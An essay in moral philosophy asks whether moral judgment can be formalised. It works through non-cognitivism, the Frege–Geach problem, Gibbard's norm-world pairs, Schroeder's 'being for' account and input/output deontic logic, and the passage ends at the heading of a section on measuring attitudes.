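# Can Moral Judgment Be Formalised? The Non-Cognitivist Objection from Emotion and Intuition

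## What it means to formalise a moral judgment

A moral judgment is a verdict on an act, a person or a state of affairs, such as that a lie was wrong or that a friend behaved decently. Philosophers have long disagreed about what sort of mental state such a verdict is. Cognitivists think it is a belief about the world, while non-cognitivists think it is closer to an attitude of approval or disapproval. The disagreement matters for formalising moral judgment because formulas seem able to handle beliefs but not attitudes. Some non-cognitivists conclude that moral judgment cannot be formalised. Some people also argue, on different grounds, that a good judge takes in a situation as a whole, which no list of weighted factors could do. A common reply is that feelings and hunches are themselves quick, rough calculations.

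### Belief or attitude

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Sentimentalism* (2014) retells a story from the primatologist Frans de Waal that makes a convenient test case. J., a handyman in a French seaside town, spent a whole day installing a skylight for a neighbour he barely knew, a job that would normally have cost more than six hundred euros in labour. The neighbour's wife cooked lunch, and the couple ate it without offering J. anything. A few days later the neighbour remarked how much fun it would be to take a scuba diving course together, at about 150 euros each. J. said he would love to but did not have the money, so the neighbour went alone.

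Most readers have a bad feeling about the neighbour and also think that he acted wrongly. Cognitivism is the view that this thought is a belief, which is true or false. For a cognitivist, someone who accepts "The neighbour treated J. badly" believes something and may be mistaken, just like someone who accepts "The neighbour borrowed J.'s ladder". Cognitivism does not require that any moral belief be true, and error theorists are cognitivists who think that all moral beliefs are false.

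Non-cognitivism is the view that moral judgments express attitudes such as approval or disapproval, not beliefs that could be true or false. An attitude here is any state of being for or against something, so preferences and plans count as well as anger. On this view, a moral judgment is like a crowd's boo at a referee, which expresses disapproval but is neither true nor false. A. J. Ayer's emotivism is an early, blunt version. Expressivism, the modern form, explains the meaning of a moral sentence by the attitude it expresses.

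The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Cognitivism vs. Non-Cognitivism* distinguishes expressing an attitude from saying that one has it. "I disapprove of what he did" is a report about the speaker, and it is false if the speaker does not care. Someone who thinks that moral sentences are such reports is still a cognitivist. Non-cognitivists think that moral sentences express attitudes the way a hiss expresses disapproval, without reporting it. Most current non-cognitivists put this less starkly than Ayer did. They allow that a moral judgment may express a belief in a secondary way, or that it may be true in a thin sense, in which calling a sentence true adds little to asserting it.

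A sizeable minority of philosophers favour non-cognitivism. In the 2020 poll reported in PhilPeople's *Survey Results*, 21% accepted or leaned toward it, while 69% accepted or leaned toward cognitivism.

### Emotion, intuition and explicit reasoning

An emotion usually has several parts. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's entry on emotion gives the example of a woman who opens her fridge and finds spoiled food. She feels nauseous, her heart slows, she wrinkles her nose, she thinks about how to get rid of the food, and she badly wants not to touch it. In some sense she also appraises it as bad. Theorists disagree about which part makes the episode an emotion. In feeling theories it is the felt quality, often the sensation of bodily change; in motivational theories it is the readiness to act; and in evaluative theories it is the appraisal.

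That dispute matters for formalisation because emotions can be treated as approximations only if they have an evaluative part. An appraisal can fit its object or fail to fit it, as when someone fears a harmless dog, but a bare sensation of a slowing heart cannot be accurate or inaccurate, so it cannot be a rough calculation of anything.

A moral intuition is a moral verdict that comes to mind without conscious steps of reasoning. By the end of the skylight story, a reader may already have condemned the neighbour in this way. Explicit reasoning moves consciously, step by step, from stated considerations to a moral conclusion. The same reader might reason that J. gave away a day of skilled work, that people who accept a large favour ought to return a small one when they get the chance, that the diving course was such a chance, and that the neighbour did not take it. Here intuition and reasoning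 lead to the same verdict, but they can lead to different ones.

Some intuitions seem to depend on how the parts of a situation relate to one another. The missing lunch is trivial by itself, and going diving alone is no offence, but each becomes part of a shabby pattern when considered alongside the day on the roof. A gestalt intuition is a moral intuition that responds to a situation as an organised whole rather than to a sum of separately weighted features.

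### Three meanings of "formalise"

People who argue about formalising moral judgment may have quite different things in mind, and much of the argument goes astray for that reason.

One way to formalise moral judgment is to build a logic for moral sentences, a set of rules that settle which moral judgments follow from which and which ones clash. Non-cognitivists have themselves built such systems. R. M. Hare held that moral judgments are prescriptions, akin to commands but universal, so a speaker who calls an act wrong is committed to calling any relevantly similar act wrong, whoever does it and whenever. Allan Gibbard, an expressivist, represents a normative judgment by the combinations of facts and norms it excludes. Each combination pairs a way the world might be with a system of norms that sorts acts into forbidden, permitted and required. The judgment that a certain act is permissible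 excludes, among others, the pairings in which the act is a lie and the norms forbid lying. This gives disapproval a logic without treating it as a belief.

Another way to formalise a moral judgment is to place moral attitudes on a numerical scale. Someone who disapproves more of the neighbour than of a person who returns a library book late might get a 6 for the first attitude and a 2 for the second. Measurement theory deals with what such numbers mean and whether a 6 is three times a 2 in any useful sense, and these questions have little to do with truth.

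The remaining kind of formalisation is an algorithm, a finite procedure that takes a description of a case and returns "wrong" or "not wrong". Moral judgment is codifiable if someone could state it as a finite set of principles that a person could apply without further moral judgment. It is computable if some algorithm produces it, whether or not anyone can state the algorithm as principles. If moral judgment is codifiable, it is also computable, but it may be computable without being codifiable.

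An objection to formalising moral judgment as a logic, a scale or an algorithm may not apply to the other two. The objection that attitudes lack truth values is a worry for the logic, while the objection that they lack units is a worry for the scale. Hare's rule about similar cases requires a speaker to judge ungrateful neighbours consistently, but it does not fix whether or how strongly to condemn them. A person could rank ten misdeeds by how much she disapproves of each, and so supply the beginnings of a scale, even if no known procedure predicts her ranking. A procedure that matched all her verdicts would be an algorithm in the full sense even if judgments that something is wrong turned out to be neither true nor false.

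A formula can represent disapproval without disapproving of anything, just as a weather model can represent rain without being wet. But while a simulated rainstorm is not a rainstorm, a simulated adding machine that gets its sums right does add. If moral judgment is like rain, an algorithm could at best match a moral judge's verdicts; if it is like addition, a good enough algorithm would be a moral judge. Non-cognitivists have some reason to favour the comparison with rain, since on their view a judge has to be for or against something. But the objection that a formula does not care concerns whether it has the attitude, and leaves open whether it represents the attitude correctly.

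### The dispute in numbered steps

The objection from approval and disapproval runs as follows.

1. A moral judgment expresses approval or disapproval, and not a belief.
2. Approval and disapproval are neither true nor false.
3. Only what is true or false can be formalised.
4. So moral judgments cannot be formalised.

The objection from gestalt intuition starts elsewhere.

5. Some moral judgments respond to a situation as an organised whole.
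6. A formula or an algorithm can only weigh features separately and add up the results.
7. So no formula or algorithm captures those judgments.

The reply treats both feelings and hunches as shortcuts.

8. Emotions and intuitions are heuristics: quick procedures that answer a hard question by answering an easier one that usually gives the same result.
9. A heuristic is itself an algorithm.
10. So an algorithm can yield the verdicts that emotion and intuition yield.

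The rejoinder appeals to conflict.

11. Emotions often conflict with explicit moral reasoning, and persist when reasoning has rejected them.
12. A mere approximation would give way once a better answer was available.
13. So emotions are not approximations of what explicit reasoning works out.

Premise 3 is the weak point of the opening argument. Hare and Gibbard accept something close to 1 and 2 and still formalise moral judgment, at least in the sense of giving it a logic. The premise gets some of its appeal from mathematics, the model of a formalised subject, which most people think of as a body of truths. In *‘Let no-one ignorant of geometry…’*, Franklin (2021) defends a close parallel between ethics and mathematics as two bodies of objective truth, and rightly remarks that non-cognitivism undermines it. If ethics is a set of techniques for getting along, "traffic rules for self-assertors"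 in a phrase he quotes, it has no truths to set beside those of geometry. But he notes that some philosophers of mathematics deny that mathematics has a subject matter and regard it as the manipulation of uninterpreted symbols. Their view does not make algebra any less formal. Without the parallel, ethics loses a defence of its objectivity, which is a different loss from the one in step 4.

Steps 5 to 7 do not mention attitudes, so a cognitivist can accept them all. She may hold that the neighbour's bad behaviour is a fact and that people grasp it by seeing the episode as a whole. Franklin, a realist, leaves room for something similar when he grants that moral perception may occur in some cases. Non-cognitivism does not imply gestalt intuition either, since a person's disapproval of each broken promise might be strictly proportional to the harm it did. The PhilPeople figures fit with this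 independence. Of those who answered the relevant question, 34% accepted or leaned toward moral particularism, roughly the view that moral judgment does not depend on general principles, while the fifth who favoured non-cognitivism can hardly be the same group. Refuting one objection therefore does not refute the other. Premise 6 holds for a weighted sum, but showing that it holds for algorithms in general would need a separate argument.

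Cushman (2013) made the reply precise by borrowing two algorithms from research on how animals and machines learn from reward. One assigns value directly to a type of action, based on past experience. The other calculates an action's value from a model of its consequences. A child who has often been in trouble for hitting may come to find it bad in itself, while an older child may find it bad because they expect it to cause a bruise, and on this account both are computing value.

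The rejoinder also has recent defenders. Levine and colleagues have proposed a model that unites several moral theories under contractualism, the family of theories that base morality on agreement. Resource-rational versions of this view let people use less demanding methods when thinking takes a lot of effort. *The challenge of moral hierarchy in resource-rational contractualism* (2026), a commentary on the proposal, cites the persistence of "model-free" decisions, which come from stored values of actions, as a sign that limited computing capacity does not by itself explain which moral process people use. A recalcitrant emotion is one that persists even though the person sincerely judges it to be unwarranted. Philosophers of emotion treat such cases as a hard test for any theory that equates emotions with judgments.

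Even a successful rejoinder would prove less than it may seem to. Step 13 is the claim that emotions do not approximate the results of reasoning. That is consistent with step 10, because a process can follow an algorithm exactly without approximating anything.

### Marr's three levels

Whether an emotion and a chain of reasoning can do the same job in different ways depends on what counts as the same job. The neuroscientist David Marr gave an answer in *Vision* (1982), using a supermarket cash register as his example.

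The top level describes what the device computes and why. The cash register adds rather than multiplies because addition fits the constraints shoppers already accept on a bill. Buying nothing should cost nothing. The total should not depend on the order of the goods, or on whether they are sorted into two piles and paid for separately. Buying an item and then returning it for a refund should bring the expenditure back to zero. Marr points out that these conditions together define addition.

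The middle level is the procedure, which consists of a way of representing the numbers and a set of steps for combining them. Arabic numerals suit the familiar method of adding the smallest digits first and carrying, while Roman numerals make the same sums awkward. The bottom level is the material that carries out the steps. A child with a pencil and a register full of transistors may follow the same steps, and two engineers once built a tic-tac-toe machine from wooden construction toys. Marr thought the levels were only loosely coupled, so many procedures can compute the same function and many materials can carry out the same procedure. Some philosophers of science object that he separated the levels too sharply and that a good explanation of the brain has to address all of them together.

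The reply in steps 8 to 10 concerns the top two levels. It claims that emotion and explicit reasoning compute the same thing by different procedures. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science entry on levels of analysis gives a non-moral example of what this would involve. To choose the option with the highest expected value, a person can multiply each payoff by its probability and add up the products, or simply pick the option with the best payoff on the most likely outcome. Suppose the most likely outcome has a probability of 60%. Option A pays 10 if it happens and nothing otherwise, while option B pays 8 either way. A person using the shortcut would pick A, but the full calculation favours B, because A has an expected value of 6 and B has an expected value of 8.

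So two procedures can disagree even when they share a target, here the quantity that the shortcut is supposed to approximate. The shortcut will also keep picking A however often somebody repeats the multiplication, unless something feeds the result back into it. Premise 12 does not account for this possibility. Conflict could still be informative because, as Marr observed, different algorithms tend to fail in very different ways when pushed to their limits, and the pattern of failures is a clue to the procedure.

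The reply has its own gap at the top level. Shoppers agree on the constraints that single out addition, but no comparable list singles out moral value, so it is unclear what an emotion would be approximating. Proposals about procedure are easier to find. Butterfill's lecture slides on moral psychology present two answers to the question of what people compute when their intuitions track wrongness. Sinnott-Armstrong and colleagues suggested in 2010 that people compute their own emotional responses, while John Mikhail has argued that they compute the morally relevant structure of the case.

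### The switch and the footbridge

Two invented dilemmas recur in this debate. In both, a runaway trolley is about to kill five people. In the switch case, a bystander can turn it onto a side track, where it will kill one person. In the footbridge case, the only way to save the five is to push a man off a bridge into the trolley's path. The PhilPeople respondents favoured turning the trolley by 63% to 13% and opposed pushing the man by 56% to 22%, with the rest giving some other answer.

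The death count is one against five in both cases, so people must be responding to something else when they judge the cases differently. According to the dual-process hypothesis, as stated in *Rethinking Moral Judgment* (Christensen and Gomila, 2026), judgments that appeal to duties and prohibitions are fast and come from emotion, while judgments that aim at the best total outcome are slow and come from deliberate reasoning. The refusal to push is a heuristic's mistake only if moral judgment should aim solely at the fewest deaths. If it should also respect a ban on using a person as a means of stopping a trolley, the refusal is correct and the judgment based on counting deaths is wrong.

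## Arguments from language and logic: judgments that are neither true nor false

Logicians usually call an argument valid when its premises cannot all be true while its conclusion is false. If moral sentences are never true or false, that definition cannot separate good moral arguments from bad ones. Read literally, it counts every argument with a moral premise as valid, since such a premise is never true. Those who infer that attitudes cannot be formalised because they lack truth values rely on this difficulty. They assume that a logic needs truth and that non-cognitivists have nothing to replace it with.

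### Exclamations, influence and commands

In *Language, Truth and Logic* (1936), Ayer argues that a moral word adds nothing to the factual content of a sentence. On his view, someone who says "You acted wrongly in stealing that money" states no more than someone who says "You stole that money". The word "wrongly" only expresses disapproval, as a horrified tone of voice would. "Stealing money is wrong" has no factual content, and Ayer compares it to writing "Stealing money" followed by specially shaped exclamation marks. Two people with different feelings about theft may quarrel, but on this view neither contradicts the other.

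Ayer still left room for moral argument. He thought most of it concerns facts, such as a person's motive or the effects of what they did. And if an opponent already disapproves of every action of some type, one can show him that a particular action belongs to that type, so he must condemn it to be consistent. Ayer even described casuistry, the working out of what a moral code implies, as "an exercise in formal logic". That concession weakens his position more than he seems to have noticed. If a man feels revulsion at theft in general but not at a particular theft, his reactions are uneven, but it is hard to see how they could be inconsistent.

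Stevenson argued in *The Emotive Meaning of Ethical Terms* (1937) that moral sentences are used mainly to change people's attitudes. He said that his view differed from older ones as irrigating a desert differs from describing it. He also distinguished disagreement in belief from disagreement in interest. If one friend wants to go to the cinema and the other to a concert, and neither will let the matter drop, they disagree, though they may have no conflicting beliefs. They can still give reasons. One mentions that Garbo is in the film and the other that Toscanini is conducting, each hoping to change what the other wants.

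For Stevenson, a reason supports a moral judgment in the way that "We'll catch cold" supports "Close the door". It may get the hearer to close the door, but it is not evidence for the command. Reasons cannot always settle a disagreement. Two people might know every consequence of a public dole and still disagree about it, because one is sympathetic by temperament and the other is not. The sympathetic one can then only try to move the other, for instance by describing vividly how the poor live. Stevenson's account explains better than Ayer's why people who differ over values discuss them. But he judges reasons by their effect on the hearer, and an argument's validity does not determine whether it persuades anyone.

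According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Rudolf Carnap treated "Killing is evil" as another way of saying "Do not kill", and inferred that there could be no moral knowledge or moral error. Hare agreed that moral judgments are close relatives of commands, but thought this made them more orderly, because commands have a logic. For example, "Take this box to the station" follows from "Take all the boxes to the station" and "This is one of the boxes".

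### Jørgensen's dilemma

Hare's boxes are an instance of a puzzle that the Danish philosopher Jørgen Jørgensen stated in the 1930s, and which *Is there a Logic of Imperatives?* quotes. By the usual definition, only sentences that can be true or false can serve as premises or conclusions, yet people evidently draw imperative conclusions from imperative premises. Vranas (2010) gives an everyday case. A restaurant has a sign telling people not to enter unless they have a reservation and are properly dressed. A bystander tells a well-dressed woman not to go in if she has no reservation, and when she asks why, he answers that it follows from the sign. It does seem to follow, although neither the sign nor his instruction is true or false.

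One response is to reason with statements about the sign instead of the sign's command. "According to the sign, people without reservations must stay out" is true, and ordinary logic applies to it. But someone who intends to ignore the sign can accept that sentence, so it only describes the prohibition. Another response is to define a valid argument as one that preserves something other than truth. Anyone who obeys the sign will also obey the bystander's instruction, so the definition can use obedience in place of truth.

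An example from Elizabeth Anscombe makes the idea less strange. Björnsson and McPherson use it in *Moral Attitudes for Non-Cognitivists* to explain what an attitude is. A shopper fills his basket from a list, while a detective following him lists what he takes. The detective's list is mistaken if it does not match the basket. The shopper's list cannot be mistaken in that way, because its function is to guide him, not to record what he does. But suppose both lists include "sausages" and "no meat". No basket could match either list, so they share a fault even though only the detective's is a description.

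Defining validity by obedience instead of truth creates a problem, which the legal philosopher Alf Ross pointed out in 1941. Anyone who obeys the command "Post the letter" also obeys "Post the letter or burn it". If valid arguments preserve obedience, the first command therefore entails the second, which seems to permit burning the letter. Philosophers still disagree about whether the inference is invalid or just odd to state. Ross nevertheless maintained in *Directives and Norms* (1968) that the lack of truth values does not rule out deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission. His example is a problem for one proposed logic of commands, and logicians can look for a better one.

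### The Frege–Geach problem

Moral sentences are harder to handle than commands, because they turn up in places where commands cannot. "If close the door, we will be warm" is not English, but "If it is wrong to torment the cat, I will stop" is. Geach (1965), in *Assertion*, built an objection to non-cognitivism on sentences of this kind. His example, with "wrong" in place of his own word "bad", goes like this:

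1. If it is wrong to do a thing, it is wrong to get your little brother to do it.
2. It is wrong to torment the cat.
3. So it is wrong to get your little brother to torment the cat.

Geach imagines a father as the speaker. When the father asserts the second sentence, he condemns tormenting the cat. When he asserts the first, he condemns nothing, since he only says what would be wrong if something else were. If "wrong" got its meaning from speakers using it to condemn, it would have that meaning in the second sentence but not in the "if" clause of the first. An argument fails if its key word changes meaning halfway, as in "Banks lend money, and this river has two banks, so part of this river lends money". The father's argument does not fail, so "wrong" must mean the same thing all four times, and its meaning cannot consist in the act of condemning.

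Geach took the point from the logician Gottlob Frege, who observed that a sentence can have the same content whether or not the speaker asserts it. Geach accepted that the father condemns something when he asserts the second premise. But in his view the act of asserting it is what condemns, and the word "wrong" contributes only its content, as "green" would. Geach credited Hare with trying to explain how something other than a statement could be a premise, but he thought Hare had offered no logic of imperatives that looked likely to cover the father's argument.

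The problem extends well beyond "if" to sentences in which people ask whether an act is wrong, deny that it is, wonder whether it was, or hope that it will not be. Schroeder (2008) points out in *What is the Frege-Geach Problem?* that "wrong" behaves in every such construction just as "green" does, although non-cognitivists think the two words have different kinds of meaning. Adding that moral sentences are true in the thin sense that many non-cognitivists allow does not help. If "It is true that tormenting the cat is wrong" merely repeats "Tormenting the cat is wrong", it cannot explain what the sentence means after "if".

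Woods, in *The Frege-Geach Problem*, calls this perhaps the most prominent challenge that non-cognitivists face in explaining moral thought and talk. It also makes it hard to use non-cognitivism against formalisation. People do reason validly with moral sentences. If attitudes could have no logic, this would count against the view that moral judgments express attitudes, and cognitivists could go on formalising them as beliefs. If attitudes can have a logic, then the lack of truth values is no obstacle. Either way, non-cognitivism fails to show that moral judgments can't be formalised. Someone could save the argument by denying that the father's argument is valid, but would then have to explain why it seems just as valid as the same argument about green things.

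### Disapproving of disapproval

Hare's reply, published in 1970, set the terms for later work. "This is not green" is true in different circumstances from "This is green", yet nobody infers that "green" changes its meaning. The word "not" turns the truth conditions of the shorter sentence into those of the longer one. Hare suggested that "not" could do the same with speech acts, turning the act that "This is good" is suited to perform into the act that "This is not good" is suited to perform. The word "good" would then make the same contribution to both sentences. Schroeder accepts that this answers the charge of shifting meanings, but he thinks non-cognitivists still have to find rules for "if", "not" and other logical words that yield the right inferences. A rule on which "not" turned every speech act into a promise to get married before July would also be a rule, but it would not explain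 why "This is good" and "This is not good" are inconsistent.

Simon Blackburn made an influential attempt in the 1980s, when he proposed that a moral "if" sentence expresses an attitude toward other attitudes. On this view, the father's first premise expresses disapproval of combining two states: disapproving of tormenting the cat and not disapproving of getting one's brother to torment it. A girl who accepts both premises but not the conclusion is in both of these states and disapproves of combining them. She is therefore in a condition that she disapproves of, and she can escape it by accepting the conclusion or giving up a premise.

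But a smoker who disapproves of smoking is also in a condition that he disapproves of, and people call him weak or hypocritical, not illogical. Critics complained that Blackburn had turned a logical error into a moral one. In 1996 Mark van Roojen sharpened the complaint into a counterexample, which compares two premises. Adapted to the cat, they are:

- If it is wrong to torment the cat, it is wrong to get your brother to torment it.
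- It is wrong to disapprove of tormenting the cat without disapproving of getting your brother to torment it.

On Blackburn's account, these two sentences express the same attitude. Yet only the first, together with the premise that tormenting the cat is wrong, entails that getting your brother to do it is wrong. The second is about how people ought to feel. Someone might accept it because disapproving of only one of the two acts sets a bad example to children, and nothing would follow about whether getting your brother to do it is wrong. Schroeder thinks van Roojen's argument refutes every theory of this type, and it is hard to see a way around it. A logic of attitudes needs a conflict like that between believing something and believing its negation, and disapproving of one's own state of mind is not a conflict of that kind.

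### Sets of worlds and norms

Gibbard tries to capture the right kind of clash by using pairs, each made up of a possible world and a system of norms. A judgment allows every pair that it does not rule out. An argument is valid if the set of pairs that all its premises allow is included in the set that its conclusion allows.

The father's argument is small enough to check by hand. If the facts stay fixed and only two acts matter, there are four systems of norms to consider.

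| System | Tormenting the cat | Getting your brother to do it | "If the first is wrong, so is the second" | "Tormenting the cat is wrong" | "Getting your brother to do it is wrong" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | forbidden | forbidden | allows | allows | allows |
| B | forbidden | permitted | rules out | allows | rules out |
| C | permitted | forbidden | allows | rules out | allows |
| D | permitted | permitted | allows | rules out | rules out |

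The first premise allows A, C and D, and the second allows A and B, so together they allow only A. The argument is valid because the conclusion allows A and C, which includes everything the premises jointly allow. Someone who accepts the premises and denies the conclusion has ruled out all four systems.

Suppose we are uncertain whether pulling the cat's tail torments it. Each of the four systems can then be paired with a world where it does or a world where it does not, which makes eight pairs. "Tormenting the cat is wrong" allows the four pairs that contain A or B. "Pulling the cat's tail torments it" allows the four pairs that contain the world where pulling the tail torments the cat. Two pairs are in both sets, and in each of them the norms, applied to the facts, forbid pulling the tail. So the moral premise and the factual one together entail that pulling the cat's tail is wrong. Ayer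 had relied on arguments of this form when he spoke of showing that an action belongs to a type his opponent condemns. Gibbard can explain why they are valid without supposing that any system of norms is true.

It is less clear what state of mind a set of pairs represents. A girl who thinks that tormenting the cat is permissible allows only C and D. A girl who has never thought about it allows all four. Neither disapproves of tormenting the cat, so they must differ in some other attitude, and we cannot tell which from the sets.

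### The trouble with "not"

Nicholas Unwin brought out this difficulty with three sentences that differ only in where the "not" goes. They all start from "Jon thinks that tormenting the cat is wrong":

- Jon does not think that tormenting the cat is wrong.
- Jon thinks that tormenting the cat is not wrong.
- Jon thinks that not tormenting the cat is wrong.

The first sentence is true of someone who has no opinion about cats, the second of someone who considers tormenting them acceptable, and the third of someone who considers it a duty. An expressivist says that Jon's original thought is disapproval of tormenting the cat. There are then only two places to put a "not". Either Jon does not disapprove of tormenting it, or Jon disapproves of not tormenting it. These match the first and third sentences, but the second, in which Jon denies the original thought, has no counterpart.

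Finding some other act for Jon to disapprove of does not help. Suppose that "Whistling is not wrong" expresses disapproval of some act X. This judgment has to clash with "Whistling is wrong", and if clashes arise only from disapproving of incompatible things, X must be incompatible with whistling. By the same reasoning, "Not whistling is not wrong" expresses disapproval of some act Y that is incompatible with not whistling. So anyone who does X is not whistling, and anyone who does Y is whistling. X and Y are therefore incompatible, and disapproving of both ought to be a clash. But "Whistling is not wrong" and "Not whistling is not wrong" are compatible, and nearly everyone accepts both.

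The distinction is familiar from deontic logic, where having no obligation to pay is different from having an obligation not to pay. Ross emphasised that these two negations differ for norms in a way that they do not for statements of fact. Any logic of obligation must keep them separate. The difficulty for expressivists is finding the same structure in attitudes.

Blackburn, Gibbard and others responded by adding a second attitude, which might be called tolerance. "Tormenting the cat is not wrong" expresses tolerance of tormenting it, and tolerance conflicts with disapproval. The proposal is plausible as psychology but explains little, because the conflict between the two attitudes is what needed explaining. Geach had already argued that to disbelieve something is to believe its negation, so a logic of belief needs only one attitude and the word "not", whereas approval and disapproval are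 genuine opposites. He also warned that a logic with a separate sign for rejection would split one valid form of argument into two for no benefit, and expressivists who adopt tolerance face much the same problem.

Schroeder also points out that "and", "or", "every" and the past tense each raise Unwin's problem again, as do their combinations, so that even fairly simple moral sentences require thousands of distinct attitudes. Gibbard, and also Terry Horgan and Mark Timmons, reply that everyone must take for granted that some attitudes conflict. This reply has some force, since nobody has a deep account of why believing something conflicts with believing its negation. But a theory of belief takes one conflict for granted and explains the rest by differences in what people believe, whereas an expressivist who relies on a hierarchy of attitudes must take another conflict for granted with each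 new construction.

In *Being For*, Schroeder then showed how an expressivist could do better by dividing disapproval into a general attitude of being for something and the specific thing one is for, such as blaming people who do the act. If Jon thinks that tormenting the cat is wrong, he is for blaming people who torment it. A "not" can now go in three places. Either Jon is not for blaming people who torment the cat, or he is for not blaming them, or he is for blaming people who do not torment it. These match Unwin's three sentences in order, and tolerance no longer has to be a separate attitude.

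On this account, the brother inference is also valid. Someone who accepts the premises is for blaming those who torment the cat. She is also for a policy of either not blaming them or blaming those who get their little brothers to do it. If she denies the conclusion, she is for not blaming the second group. No one could carry out all three policies together. Her mistake is like intending to spend all of Monday in Paris and all of it in Rome, which is much closer to a contradiction than the smoker's hypocrisy is.

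Schroeder himself concludes that the theory's drawbacks are too great. People mix moral and factual clauses, as in "Tormenting the cat is wrong or grass is green". If "or" combines things that the speaker is for, then "Grass is green" must also express being for something. His best candidate was being for proceeding as if grass is green. A theory meant to cover moral words therefore also requires a new account of ordinary belief. Even with that account, he argues, the theory cannot handle tense, words such as "might", or quantifiers such as "most". In his view, the behaviour of moral words makes non-cognitivism look like "a very unpromising hypothesis about natural language semantics".

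That conclusion is only about English, and the case against formalisation needs a stronger one. Schroeder's construction handles "not", "and", "or" and "if" by giving attitudes something like the structure of beliefs. If even a small language of attitudes can have a working logic, then some things that are neither true nor false can be formalised, whether or not English is such a language.

### Giving some of the truth back

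Hybrid expressivists hold that a moral judgment expresses both an attitude and a belief, and they try to explain the logic of moral arguments through the belief. Their model is the insulting word, which classifies people and conveys contempt for them, yet still fits into "if" clauses. *The Case of the Disappearing Semicolon* quotes Daniel Boisvert's version of Geach's argument, in which every line has two parts. For example, "Tormenting the cat is wrong" first ascribes some factual property F to tormenting the cat and then boos things that are F. The factual parts form an ordinary valid argument, and the boo is the same in every line.

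If this works, the logical relations hold between the beliefs, and the attitude only accompanies them. Bex-Priestley and Gamester (2023), in *Sidestepping the Frege–Geach Problem*, argue that hybrid expressivists cannot accept this, because on their own view the belief can be true without the moral judgment being true, and vice versa. Suppose that F is causing needless pain. A callous person may agree that tormenting the cat causes needless pain but deny that it is wrong, and the hybrid theorist does not want to say that this person has contradicted the facts. But if the belief can be true when the moral judgment is not, an argument that preserves the truth of the beliefs need not preserve whatever matters about the judgments. Bex-Priestley and Gamester recommend that expressivists explain what it is to think that two moral sentences are inconsistent, instead of trying to explain directly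 what makes them inconsistent. This is a question about a state of mind, which expressivists are better placed to answer.

A more radical proposal treats non-cognitivism as a theory of how moral words come to have their meanings, and leaves the meanings themselves to ordinary semantics. Its supporters hope to keep the usual logic instead of having to build a new one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports some scepticism about how much they would gain, and notes that the usual reasons for being a non-cognitivist may not support this version of the view. The proposal would be the easiest to formalise, since moral sentences would go into the same logic as any others.

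### Norms as pairs

Expressivists try to recover a logic from states of mind, whereas Makinson and van der Torre (2003), in *What is Input/Output Logic?*, start from norms and leave states of mind out. They accept that a norm can be respected or violated but cannot be true or false, and they complain that deontic logicians often forget this. In their system, a conditional norm is an ordered pair (a, x), where a describes a situation and x describes what ought to be the case in it. A moral or legal code is a set of such pairs, G. Logic does not determine which norms belong to G and serves only as the code's "secretarial assistant".

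In the simplest version the assistant works in three stages. It takes a description of the situation, A, and adds everything that follows from it by ordinary logic. It then finds each norm whose first member is on the enlarged list and collects the second members. Finally it adds everything that follows from those. If Cn stands for adding the logical consequences, the result is

out(G, A) = Cn(G(Cn(A))).

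In these logics, the input and output descriptions can be true or false, but the norms cannot. A fact given as input does not itself become an obligation, so the fact that someone has stolen money does not imply that he ought to have stolen it. Researchers have since written software for some of these logics, so a computer can derive obligations from norms that have not been assigned truth values.

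The harder cases concern what to do after a violation. The neighbour in the skylight story should have given J. lunch; since he did not, he should apologise. Makinson and van der Torre give an example in which two norms conflict after a violation. Under the first, a cottage should have neither a fence nor a dog. Under the second, if it has a dog, it should have both a fence and a warning sign. Suppose that the cottage has a dog. It should then have a fence under the second norm, but the first norm applies in every situation, so it should also not have a fence.

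Their remedy is to keep as many of the norms as possible without producing an output that contradicts the situation. The first norm requires that there be no dog, but there is one, so that norm drops out. The second remains, and the owner should put up a fence and a sign. That seems right, but they admit that the answer depends on how one words the code. If the first norm is split into "no fence" and "no dog", only the ban on dogs has to go. Either the ban on fences or the second norm can then stay, but not both, and the method does not choose between them. Makinson and van der Torre ask whether this sensitivity to wording is a virtue or a vice and do not settle it. For a moral code it looks like a vice, since few people have a definite view on whether their disapproval of fences and dogs is one norm or two.

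Input/output logic handles Jørgensen's problem better than Geach's. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Non-Cognitivism in Ethics* treats both problems as part of the logic of norms, but solving one may not solve the other. In a pair (a, x), both members are ordinary descriptions, and Makinson and van der Torre deliberately keep norms out of "if" clauses. But the father's first premise, that if doing a thing is wrong, then so is getting your brother to do it, has a norm in its "if" clause. One could treat the premise as a policy for editing codes of norms, so that whoever adds a norm against an act also adds one against delegating it. That would yield the right conclusion about the cat, but the father's sentence would no longer be a premise.

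Unwin's distinction resembles one between two kinds of permission. A code permits an act negatively if it contains no obligation to the contrary, and positively if it grants permission explicitly or the permission follows from one it grants. Not thinking that whistling is wrong resembles negative permission, and thinking that it is not wrong resembles positive permission. Makinson and van der Torre can handle the difference by keeping a list of permissions beside the list of obligations, as legislators routinely do. The expressivists were troubled by the question of whether a person's mind contains such a second list.

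### Feelings that clash without error

The logics that come closest to success depend on which attitude moral judgments are taken to express. Gibbard built his system on accepting norms in his 1990 book, and rebuilt it in 2003 on something like planning. Plans suit this purpose because they can be inconsistent with each other in a way that desires can't. Someone who intends to spend all of Monday in Paris and all of Monday in Rome has made a mistake and has to drop one intention, but someone who would love to do both may only face a hard choice.

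Many feelings are more like wishes than plans in this respect. A girl might recoil from tormenting the cat but feel only amusement when her little brother does it at her suggestion. If her disapproval is the recoil, she has reacted unevenly, as Ayer's man did, but has made no logical error. If her disapproval is a policy of blaming people who torment cats, she is inconsistent when she accepts the father's first premise but still intends not to blame people who get their brothers to do it. On Gibbard's own account, as Björnsson and McPherson describe it, to judge an act wrong is to plan to feel guilt and resentment, and a person can have such a plan without the feelings.

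Non-cognitivists have therefore gained a logic partly by moving away from raw emotion. Pangs and shudders may well have no logic, as an opponent of formalisation could still argue. But moral judgments support inferences, so if pangs and shudders do not, moral judgments must express something else, or something more.

Even where attitudes have a logic, people may not follow it, and the same is true of belief. Nobody believes every consequence of what they believe, and many people who accept the rules of arithmetic still get sums wrong. Gibbard's complete plans settle what to do in every possible circumstance, and no human being has one. His sets also represent only what a person rules out, not how certain she is or how strongly she disapproves. They imply that a girl who accepts the father's premises is committed to his conclusion, but they don't show whether she feels any worse about involving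 her brother.

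## Measuring attitudes: when approval and disapproval can be given numbers

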